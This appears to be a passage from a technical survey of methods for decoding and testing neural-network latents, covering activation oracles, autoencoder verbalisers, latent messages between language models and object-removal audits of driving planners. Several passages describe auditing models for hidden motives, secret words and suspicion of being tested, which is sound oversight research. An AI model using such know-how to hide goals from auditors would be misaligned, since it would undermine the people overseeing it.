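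The oracle may have learned to ignore the hidden word because the word affected the activations in every training example but was never the answer to a question. A probe doesn't have this problem, because it is trained to predict the quantity the tester wants to read. The experiments covered one base model and five words, so it is too early to say how common this kind of failure is. An auditor can reduce the risk by also using an oracle trained on the original model.

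### How far to trust an oracle's confidence

An oracle often answers even when it has little evidence. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) compares ways to estimate how likely an answer is to be correct. It tests four oracles on the secret-word task with 20 possible words, using 6,000 questions for each method and oracle. The table gives the range across the four oracles. AUROC measures how well the score separates correct answers from wrong ones.

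| Source of the confidence score | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| A number from 0 to 100 written by the oracle | 22–43% | 0.56–0.78 | 0.40–0.53 |
| The probability of the answer's tokens | 22–43% | 0.04–0.26 | 0.67–0.91 |
| Agreement among 20 sampled answers | 22–43% | 0.06–0.18 | 0.72–0.89 |
| Probabilities of the 20 possible words | 53–65% | 0.08–0.13 | 0.92–0.96 |

The confidence percentages that the oracle writes don't distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones. In one case, the target's hidden word was "blue", and the oracle wrote 100% for both a correct and an incorrect answer. Agreement among sampled answers was 75% for the correct answer and 10% for the incorrect one.

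Comparing the 20 words directly also improved accuracy, because most wrong answers in free text were generic words such as "secret" or "password". On those questions, the direct comparison found the right word a third to half of the time, so the activations contained information that the written answer missed. But this method needs a list of possible answers, which an auditor looking for an unknown problem doesn't have. Without such a list, the safest choice is to rely on agreement among repeated answers, which requires generating 20 answers instead of one.

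Generic answers are a problem on other tasks too. Torrielli and colleagues cite tests by Jakkli and colleagues in which about half of an oracle's free-text answers on safety tasks were too vague to check.

### The decoder's own knowledge

If an oracle correctly answers that a country's currency is the dollar, the answer may come from the target's activations or from the oracle's general knowledge. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) investigates this using earlier decoders of the same kind. In the paper, privileged information is information available from the target's internal states but not from its inputs and outputs.

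One experiment gave a language model the original text and the question, without any activations. With Llama 3.1, it answered 64% of questions correctly, the same as a decoder trained to read activations. With Ministral, it did better than the decoder (68% against 61%). These benchmarks therefore can't show that a decoder reads anything beyond the input text.

Next, the researchers taught the target model facts about invented people, such as their countries and favourite foods, and asked the decoder about them. When the facts matched what the names suggested, the trained decoder got 72% of the countries right. When they shuffled the facts between people, accuracy fell to 3%. With invented names and answers, it was zero.

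They then trained the decoder on facts about another set of invented people. Whether the target had also learned these facts made no measurable difference to the decoder's average accuracy over six kinds of fact, which was 24% when the target had learned them and 27% when it had not.

The objection is decisive against some benchmarks but not against activation decoders in general. Karvonen and colleagues answer it with tests in which neither the input nor general knowledge reveals the answer. In their own version of the shuffled test, an untrained decoder scored about 5%, while their oracles reached about 14% on open models and 35% on Claude Haiku 3.5. The secret-word task is even better evidence, because without activations the oracle's input is identical for all 20 words, so it can't be right more than 5% of the time. All four oracles that Torrielli and colleagues tested scored well above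 that.

Whether privileged information matters depends on the test. To check whether an image encoder has preserved a pedestrian, a tester only needs to recover something that was in the input. The decoder can still mislead the tester by relying on background knowledge, for instance by adding a pedestrian because the latent indicates a zebra crossing.

An autoencoder's verbaliser is a copy of the target and shares its knowledge, which makes one of the method's best results harder to interpret. In an auditing exercise reported in Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), an AI agent tried to discover a model's hidden motive. Without access to the target's training data, the agent succeeded in 12% to 15% of attempts with the autoencoder and in less than 3% with other interpretability tools. But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had built the verbaliser from the model with the hidden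 motive, so its weights already contained knowledge of that motive. An explanation that names the motive is therefore correct about the model, but it is weaker evidence about the particular activation.

### Activations of an image generator

*Interpreting Diffusion Model Activations in Natural Language* (Yamamoto, Yoshida and Shimizu, November 2026) extended Activation Oracles to Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, a diffusion model that generates images in 28 steps. Its activations form a grid of vectors that differ in size from a language model's, so a small convolutional network condenses the grid to 64 vectors of the right size. These replace the oracle's activations at its placeholders. Training paired about 2.5 million questions about finished images with activations from partway through their generation.

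At step 6, the oracle already answered more questions about the finished image correctly than a vision-language model given a preview decoded at the same step. The comparison favours the oracle, because it was trained on activations from that step, whereas the vision-language model was a standard one. Two controls give better evidence that the oracle reads the activations. Its accuracy was low when the researchers removed the activations or shuffled them between images, so it was not just guessing typical answers. Layout, lighting and viewpoint were readable early, while textures, clothing and colours became much more readable at later steps.

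### Cross-checks

Users of text decoders have several ways to catch false statements:

- Compare claims with the input. Details such as names and quotations are easy to check when the text is available.
- Give more weight to themes than to details, and to claims that recur. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues decoded the last ten tokens of each text and found that claims appearing at several positions were more often true.
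- Remove or shuffle the activations. If the answers stay the same, they come from the decoder.
- Delete a claim and measure the reconstruction error. Deleting true claims does more damage on average, but the differences are too noisy to settle individual cases.
- Change the input in a way that should have a known effect. To test whether explanations can reveal that a model is treating a task as a test, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues rewrote test prompts to look more realistic. Signs of this in the explanations became less common or stayed the same in all 11 tests.
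- Confirm important findings with another method.

Claude Opus 4.6 gave the answer to a sum as 491, although a deliberately faulty calculator had returned 492. The verbaliser's explanations suggested that the model had worked out 491 before using the calculator. An attribution graph, which estimates how much internal features contribute to an output, also showed a feature for "ends in 91" before the calculator's result. Because the two methods work differently, their agreement is better evidence than a second explanation from the same verbaliser would be.

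Developers who can still train the target model can make such checks more reliable. Dingeto added auxiliary heads to a small language model so that chosen words stayed easy to decode from its activations. An independent probe then distinguished true claims about those words from false ones with an AUROC of 0.96, compared with 0.82 without the heads. Dingeto also edited explanations to make them false while keeping their reconstruction scores high, which removed about 87% of the drop in score that a false claim normally causes. The probe still detected these false claims with an AUROC of 0.95 when the model had the heads, but did no better than guessing (0.51) when it didn't.

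The computation required limits how often testers can apply these checks. A natural language autoencoder generates about 500 tokens for every activation, so decoding ten neighbouring tokens to look for recurring claims produces about 5,000 tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to decode every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens, so testers have to choose which parts to examine. In one of their tests, the target model's responses explicitly stated a suspicion that it was being tested, but decoding 50 randomly chosen tokens from each response often missed this suspicion.

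## Testing whether the next module uses the decoded information

A decoder can read a pedestrian's speed correctly from a latent even if the planner would choose the same path without that information. To find out whether the planner uses the speed, a tester has to run a replacement test, which means changing the latent and recording what happens to the path.

### Why recoverable information may go unused

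Training rarely pushes an encoder to discard harmless information. An encoder trained on general photographs may keep the colour of parked cars, and an auxiliary head may force it to keep speed, whether or not planning requires them. The planner may also have an easier source for the same information, as VAD did when it received the car's own speed directly.

Du and colleagues trained one language model to act on hidden states sent by another. Their loss includes a term that rewards the receiver for responding differently to hidden states from the current task than to those from another task. Without that term, the receiver learned to ignore the hidden states and rely on the written task description. Its success rate on simulated household tasks fell from 70.5% to 58.8%, below the 62.1% that the system reached when no hidden states were sent.

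A probe can also succeed by reading a correlated property instead of the intended one. *Understanding AI from the Inside* gives the example of a part-of-speech probe that reads how common a word is. In such cases, the next module might use only the correlated property.

*Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) studied a network whose two modules update separate internal states while solving puzzles such as Sudoku and mazes. Linear probes could read many task variables from both states. But removing the directions the probes found did about as much damage as removing random ones, and much less than intervening on a whole state. In mazes, disabling one of the two states lowered the share of valid paths by 32.5 percentage points but hardly changed the accuracy of individual output symbols, so the measured effect also depended on the choice of outcome.

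### Readable steps in neural module networks

Neural module networks pass readable outputs between their modules but have a similar problem. They answer a question about a picture by running a short program. For the sentence "all the dogs are black", a find module marks the dogs, a filter module keeps the black ones, a count module counts both groups, and a final module compares the two numbers. Find and filter typically output a map or a list of probabilities over the image, so a person can inspect every step.

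Hu, Andreas and colleagues (*Explainable Neural Computation via Stack Neural Module Networks*, 2018) tested whether such steps help people understand a network. They compared their network, Stack-NMN, with MAC, which also works in steps but has no specialised modules. Both answered questions about images of simple shapes. People rated how clear the steps were, from 1 to 4. In a separate test, they saw the steps but not the answer and judged whether the network had answered correctly. Random guessing would score 50%.

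| Network | Clarity | Correct judgements | Accuracy of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stack-NMN, trained with expert-chosen steps | 3.47 | 54.5% ± 6.9 | 96.5% |
| Stack-NMN, trained without them | 3.33 | 62.5% ± 6.7 | 93.0% |
| MAC | 2.46 | 56.5% ± 6.9 | 98.9% |

People found Stack-NMN's steps much clearer than MAC's. They rated the version of Stack-NMN trained with expert-chosen steps clearest, but they could predict failures better than chance only for the version trained without them. The researchers suspect that the version trained with expert-chosen steps had learned to imitate the experts' sequence of modules without solving the problem that way. The margins of error overlap, so the ranking is uncertain, but a high clarity rating seems to be weak evidence that people can predict what a network will do.

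*Obtaining Faithful Interpretations from Compositional Neural Networks* (Subramanian, Bogin and colleagues, 2020) measured whether each module does the job its name suggests. The networks judged whether a sentence correctly described a pair of photographs. People drew the correct boxes for each step in 536 examples. The networks ran the correct program for each example, so mistakes in choosing a program could not affect the score. A module's box counted as correct if its probability was above 0.5 and it overlapped enough with a hand-drawn box.

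Precision $P$ is the share of the module's boxes that are correct, and recall $R$ is the share of the hand-drawn boxes that the module finds. The faithfulness score combines them:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

If there are four dogs and find marks five boxes, three of which match different dogs, precision is 0.6, recall is 0.75 and $F_1$ is 0.67.

| Count module | Accuracy of answers | Faithfulness |
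|---|---|---|
| Flexible network | 71.2% | 0.11 |
| Adds up the probabilities | 68.4% | 0.28 |
| Also allows for overlapping boxes | 69.6% | 0.28 |
| The same, with two changes to training and input | 68.7% | 0.47 |

The highest possible faithfulness was 0.89, because the candidate boxes didn't always match the hand-drawn ones. The most accurate of these networks was by far the least faithful. Its count module received image features as well as probabilities, so it could do much of the finding itself. In one example, the find module's probabilities were meaningless for most boxes, but the count module still output the correct number, three.

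A count module that only adds up probabilities can't compensate for the find module's mistakes, so a wrong count leads to a useful correction to the find module. But adding probabilities can also produce a count of one when each box is unlikely to contain the object, as when 20 boxes have a probability of 5% each.

The two changes in the last row address other ways that one module can do another's work. In "red car", the language model's vector for "car" also contains information about "red", so the find module may mark only red cars and leave the filter module with nothing to do. Subramanian and colleagues therefore hid the other words from find. They also trained find and filter on labelled examples first.

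More faithful networks did not generalise better on photographs. But on questions about written passages, training on the modules' correct outputs raised the answer score for kinds of comparison unseen in training from 32.3 to 78.3 out of 100.

A faithfulness score compares a module's output with what a person expects, so it does not measure whether the next module uses that output. A tester could check this by replacing the find module's boxes with the hand-drawn ones and recording whether the count changes.

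### Removing, swapping and editing a latent

A replacement test applies the same idea to latents. The tester keeps the receiving module's weights, other inputs and random numbers fixed, and changes only the latent in one of three ways:

1. Remove the latent, so that the receiver works without it.
2. Swap in a latent that the same upstream module produced for a different example.
3. Edit one property, such as a pedestrian's speed, and leave the rest as it was.

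Let $Y(x, z)$ be 1 if the receiver gets example $x$ right with latent $z$, and 0 otherwise. If $z(x)$ is the example's own latent and $z(x')$ comes from another example, the average effects are

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{presence effect} &= \mathbb{E}\big[Y(x, z(x)) - Y(x, \varnothing)\big], \\
\text{content effect} &= \mathbb{E}\big[Y(x, z(x)) - Y(x, z(x'))\big].
\end{aligned}$$

The presence effect shows whether it matters that the module receives a latent, and the content effect shows whether it matters which latent it receives. For a planner, the tester can record how far the planned path moves instead of whether an answer is right.

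Gazzaev, Muravyov and colleagues (2026) report a clear positive result in *Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents*. They gave two language models different parts of the facts needed to answer a question. The sender sent the receiver four vectors of 128 numbers each, and only the receiver's answer counted.

| Task | No message | Right message | Another example's message |
|---|---|---|---|
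| Chains of invented facts | 8.6% | 72.9% | 9.3% |
| Request for a code, then a reply | 9.8% | 100% | 0% |
| Science questions (QASC) | 72.6% | 80.8% | 46.8% |

On the science questions, the content effect is 34.0 points. Compared with no message, the right message adds 8.2 points and a wrong message subtracts 25.8. A content effect therefore measures how much the receiver depends on the latent, which can be much more than the latent helps.

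Gazzaev and colleagues also changed single facts. On the first task, the receiver changed its answer in 89.4% of cases, and in 72.9% it chose the answer the new fact implied. On the second task, it chose the implied answer every time. A change in the predicted direction is better evidence that the receiver uses the information than a drop in accuracy, which could have many causes.

The vectors were trained for these tasks, so the results don't show that receivers generally use latents. For the science questions, training also favored messages that preserved the answer label. The receiver may therefore have relied partly on the sender's predicted answer, and not only on the scientific fact.

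#### Editing with a probe

If a linear probe with weights $w$ reads speed from a latent, the smallest change that raises its reading by $\delta$ is

$$z' = z + \delta\,\frac{w}{\|w\|^2}.$$

For $w = (3, 4)$ and $\delta = 1$, the tester adds $(0.12, 0.16)$, and the reading rises by $3 \times 0.12 + 4 \times 0.16 = 1$. To remove the property instead, the tester can subtract the part of the latent that lies along $w$:

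$$z' = z - \frac{w^\top z}{\|w\|^2}\,w.$$

*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) credits this approach to amnesic probing, which Elazar and colleagues introduced in 2021. They found that a probe's accuracy on a property need not match how much the task depends on that property. Editing the explanations in natural language autoencoders, described earlier, works the same way, with text in place of a probe.

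If the output doesn't change, the receiver may still use the property. Suppose the latent contains an exact copy of the speed and a rougher one. A probe will rely mostly on the exact copy, so the edit will mostly change that copy. If the planner uses the rough copy, the path stays the same even though it depends on speed. A better test is to swap in the latent from a simulated scene that differs only in the pedestrian's speed, because this changes every copy. Redundant copies could also explain why removing the probes' directions had so little effect in the puzzle-solving network.

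Huang and Chang point out that swapping vectors shows which ones influence the answer, but not whether those vectors contain reliable information about the task or only intermediate signals. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) therefore recommends first identifying the information upstream, then changing it and checking whether the downstream computation changes as expected.

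### Why random noise is a poor replacement

Replacing a latent with random numbers destroys its content, but it also usually gives the receiver a kind of input it never encountered in training. The receiver may fail because the input is strange and not because it lacks the information, or it may ignore the noise and perform almost normally. Du and colleagues' results for their smallest receiver vary greatly with the kind of noise.

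| Message | Success rate | Loss compared with the right message |
|---|---|---|
| Right message | 61.2% | – |
| None | 50.5% | 10.7 points |
| From a different task | 53.6% | 7.6 points |
| White noise | 57.4% | 3.8 points |
| Gaussian noise, same mean and covariance | 44.5% | 16.7 points |
| Gaussian noise, same covariance, mean of zero | 13.8% | 47.4 points |

Tests using only noise could give estimates of the content's value anywhere from 3.8 to 47.4 points. Using a message from another task gives 7.6 points, which is a better estimate because the message has a realistic form. This may still be too high, because training explicitly rewarded this receiver for responding differently to mismatched messages.

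Replacing the latent with zeros or an average can also give the planner false information instead of none. In the earlier example of a latent with signed velocity, zero is the value for a pedestrian standing still.

Cheng, Das and Ramnath (2026) show in *When Does Latent Communication Pay?* that replacing a module's input with zeros can greatly overstate how much the module uses the information in it. They tested LatentMAS, in which one language model passes its key-value cache, the stored vectors for the text it has processed, to the next. On medical exam questions, replacing the cache with zeros lowered accuracy by 14.7 points, while replacing it with the cache from another question lowered accuracy by only 0.4 points (90% interval −1.3 to 2.1). The receiving model needed a well-formed cache, but it hardly mattered which question the cache came from.

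A content effect near zero can mean that the latent doesn't deliver the information or that the receiver doesn't need it. To distinguish these two cases, Cheng and colleagues created a task that the receiver can't solve alone. The sender receives four invented names, each with a code word, and the receiver has to choose the name that goes with a given code word.

With the right cache, the main model answered all 500 questions correctly in each of three runs. When the sender had an irrelevant list, the score was 23% to 25%, about what guessing among four names would give. When the cache came from another question, about 64% of the answers matched that question's correct option. LatentMAS can therefore transfer information, and a near-zero effect on ordinary benchmarks suggests that the receiver doesn't need it there. Of two other systems tested the same way, one transferred only part of the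 information and the other transferred no detectable information.

Tolerance of noise is equally hard to interpret. In *HyLaT*, Mou, Wang and colleagues (2026) let language models exchange latents together with short written answers. Moderate noise in the latents barely affected accuracy, which the researchers attribute to the answers being sent as text. The latents also clustered by subject area, but this shows only that they contain information about the subject. Swapping latents between questions while keeping the text fixed would test more directly whether the receiving model uses them.

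### An audit of messages between language models

In July 2026, Zhang and Emu (2026), in *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?*, published a more detailed audit of LatentMAS. They compared four settings for the receiver:

- no message
- a message that the sender produced for a different question of similar length
- a message that the receiver produced for itself, with the same amount of computation
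- the sender's message for the current question

These settings, together with a decoder, provide five measures.

| Question | How to answer it |
|---|---|
| Does the message reveal whether the sender's own answer is correct? | Decode the sender's correctness from the message |
| Does having a message change the receiver's predictions? | Compare predictions for the current message and no message |
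| Does it matter which question the message is about? | Compare predictions for the current message and another question's |
| Does content about the current question improve accuracy? | Compare accuracy for the same two messages |
| Does a separate sender improve accuracy? | Compare accuracy for the current message and the receiver's own |

If $U$ is the accuracy in each setting, the total effect of communication splits exactly into two parts:

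$$U_{\text{current}} - U_{\text{none}} = \big(U_{\text{other}} - U_{\text{none}}\big) + \big(U_{\text{current}} - U_{\text{other}}\big).$$

The first part is the effect of a message about the wrong question, and the second is the effect of content about the right one. On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, the values for the model Qwen3-4B were

$$-1.00 = -6.17 + 5.17 \text{ points}.$$

Suppose the receiver scores 80.00% alone, 73.83% with a message about another problem, and 79.00% with the right message. Receiving a message would in itself lower the score by 6.17 points, and having the right content would raise it by 5.17 points. These two effects nearly cancel, so comparing only 80% with 79% would make communication appear to do almost nothing.

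The content effect can be split further:

$$U_{\text{current}} - U_{\text{other}} = \big(U_{\text{self}} - U_{\text{other}}\big) + \big(U_{\text{current}} - U_{\text{self}}\big).$$

Here the last term was −2.00 points, with an interval that includes zero. In the same example, the receiver would therefore score 81.00% with a message it had produced itself. The content was useful, but there is no sign that it had to come from a separate sender.

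| Benchmark and model | Total effect | Wrong-question message | Right content |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Qwen3-4B | −1.00 | −6.17 | +5.17 |
| GSM8K, Qwen3-8B | +1.67 | +3.96 | −2.29 |
| MATH-500, Qwen3-4B | +15.00 | +8.33 | +6.67 |
| MATH-500, Qwen3-8B | +10.00 | +8.13 | +1.88 |
| ARC-Challenge, Qwen3-4B | −0.63 | −2.97 | +2.34 |
| ARC-Challenge, Qwen3-8B | 0.00 | −1.56 | +1.56 |

For the larger model, both parts of the GSM8K result change sign. On MATH-500, which contains competition problems, when the message is about a different problem, the smaller model keeps more than half of its 15-point gain and the larger model keeps nearly all of its gain. Yet the larger model's accuracy is 10.00 points higher with the sender's message than with its own (95% interval 2.50 to 20.00). This difference equals the total effect, so the larger model's own message is no better than none.

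These gains come from small samples. The 15-point gain is a net difference of 9 problems out of 60 in a single run, and the 10-point gain is 4 out of 40. On GSM8K, both parts of the smaller model's result differ from zero by more than chance would explain, but larger tests by Cheng and colleagues cast doubt on the size of the content effect. Using 500 questions in each of five runs, they found a content effect within 2.8 points of zero on GSM8K and ARC-Challenge for three sizes of Qwen3. Their set-up differs in detail, so their tests are not an exact replication. The decomposition is still arithmetically valid, but the individual numbers are rough.

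Zhang and Emu measured how much the receiver's probabilities for the first word or word fragment of its answer changed between settings, but these changes were a poor guide to its accuracy. On MATH-500, accuracy rose even in runs where the probabilities hardly changed. They probably changed so little because long solutions often begin with the same stock phrases whatever the message contains.

#### How well correctness could be decoded

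Zhang and Emu define a measure of how much the message reveals about the sender's correctness, but they report no value for it in their results. The audit therefore doesn't show whether a message is more useful when the sender's correctness can be decoded from it.

Their method would compute a lower bound on the mutual information between the message and the sender's correctness, and compare it with the bound after shuffling the labels. The score has a low ceiling if the sender is usually right. With 90% correct answers, the uncertainty about correctness is

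$$-0.9\log_2 0.9 - 0.1\log_2 0.1 \approx 0.47 \text{ bits},$$

so even a perfect decoder could gain no more than that. Among 100 questions, it would also have only about 10 wrong answers to learn from.

### Removing objects from a driving planner

If a planner receives a separate query for each object, a tester can remove one object at a time. *CADET* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses this to find planners that react to things that shouldn't affect them. For example, a planner trained to imitate human drivers may brake for mailboxes if the drivers in the recordings often slowed down near them.

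CADET doesn't retrain the planner. It first computes the normal path, then removes each object query $i$ in turn, runs the planning part again and measures how far the path moves:

$$r_i = \|\text{path} - \text{path without } i\|, \qquad I_i = \frac{r_i}{\max_j r_j}.$$

The influence $I_i$ is 1 for the object that moves the path most. Influence alone can't identify a bad habit, because a pedestrian on the road should have a large influence. CADET therefore also computes a physics score from the object's decoded attributes:

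$$\rho_i = c_i \cdot \max(\pi_i, \tau_i) \cdot \omega_i.$$

Here $c_i$ is the detector's confidence, $\pi_i$ is how much the object or its expected movement overlaps the car's route, and $\omega_i$ is a weight for the type of object. The urgency $\tau_i$ rises from 0 to 1 as the time to collision shortens. A pedestrian with a confidence of 0.9, an overlap of 0.2, an urgency of 0.75 and a weight of 1 gets $0.9 \times 0.75 = 0.675$.

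The combined score is high if an object has a strong influence that physics doesn't justify:

$$s_i = I_i\,(1 - \rho_i)\,(1 + \lambda\sigma_i).$$

The term $\sigma_i$ measures how much the influence varies between conditions such as sun and rain, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. CADET flags objects with a score above 0.5. If $\rho_i$ is at least 0.6, it sets the score to 0 so that it doesn't flag objects that clearly matter.

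#### Results on generated scenes and on SparseDrive

Recordings don't show which reactions are mistaken, so Guo and colleagues generated 400 simple scenes and wrote a mock planner with two built-in faults. The planner brakes for mailboxes in all weather and for billboards only in sunshine. The last column below gives the result of applying the formula to the average values, without the $\sigma_i$ term.

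| Object | Influence | Physics score | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle in or entering the lane | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0 (protected) |
| Pedestrian | 0.74 | 0.82 | 0 (protected) |
| Tree | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Mailbox | 0.84 | 0.06 | 0.79 |
| Billboard | 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.25 |

The billboard's average is low because it combines sunny scenes with others in which the planner doesn't react. When scored object by object, CADET found 89% of the unjustified reactions, and 95% of its flags were correct, for an $F_1$ of 0.92. Influence alone scored only 0.50 because it also flagged vehicles and pedestrians, and the physics score alone scored only 0.31 because it flagged every tree. CADET's $F_1$ fell to 0.61 on a mock planner with weaker faults. The benchmark suits the method because the objects that shouldn't matter are mostly stationary and away from the lane, which is close to what the physics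 score measures.

Guo and colleagues then examined SparseDrive, a published planner, on 81 frames of real driving with 4,016 object queries. Removing an object with a high physics score changed the path by an average of 0.046 relative to the path's size, compared with 0.005 for an object with a low score. This difference, a ratio of about 9.5, suggests that SparseDrive mostly reacts to the right objects.

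The most influential irrelevant object in each frame changed the path by 0.048 on average, as much as a typical relevant object. Guo and colleagues conclude that the planner sometimes relies heavily on objects that can't matter. But they are comparing a maximum with an average. Each frame contains about 40 irrelevant objects, and the largest of 40 values will be well above their average even if the differences are mostly noise. A fairer comparison would use the most influential relevant object in each frame.

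When the researchers removed the flagged objects, the average path error rose from 0.89 to 0.96 m and the collision rate from 0.00% to 0.08%. They see the small change as evidence that path error can't detect unjustified reactions. But the change would also be small if some of the flagged objects had been slightly useful to the planner.

A natural way to check the repaired planner is to delete all objects with low physics scores and see whether the path stays the same. This test is circular if the repair has already removed exactly those objects, because the path can't change and the planner gets a perfect score whether or not the repair was correct. The experiments on generated scenes avoided this problem by inserting new irrelevant objects. The experiments on real recordings used only a version of the circular test, in which stability rose slightly, from 0.887 to 0.896.

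Removing one object at a time can also miss a dependence. If two pedestrians are crossing together and either one alone would make the car brake, the car still brakes when only one is removed, so neither appears to have any influence. Removing both would reveal the dependence. Guo and colleagues plan to add a test for groups of objects.

#### The physics score depends on perception

Guo and colleagues describe the physics score as an external reference because it comes from geometry rather than from statistics of the training data. But the positions, speeds and confidences in the formula come from the planner's perception modules, which learned from training data. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that the score covers only what the detector outputs.

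This can make a correct reaction look like a fault. Suppose a pedestrian is standing in the car's lane, half hidden by a van, and the detector's confidence is 0.3. With full overlap and a weight of 1, the physics score is 0.3. If the planner brakes for the pedestrian, the influence may be 1, which would make the combined score $1 \times (1 - 0.3) = 0.7$. CADET would flag the pedestrian, and its repair would remove them from the planner's input.

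The planner may well be right in such a case, because the query can contain evidence that the decoded box and confidence omit. The same possibility came up with monitors, where latents might add information to the decoded outputs. An object that the detector misses completely is harder to audit, because it may have no query to remove and no attributes to score.

In the generated scenes, random errors in position, speed and confidence lowered CADET's $F_1$ only from 0.92 to 0.90. Real detectors also make systematic errors, such as low confidence for most half-hidden pedestrians, which random noise doesn't reproduce. On labelled recordings, a tester can compute the physics score from hand-drawn boxes instead and count how many flags disappear. On the road, a separate sensor with its own detector could supply the positions and speeds.
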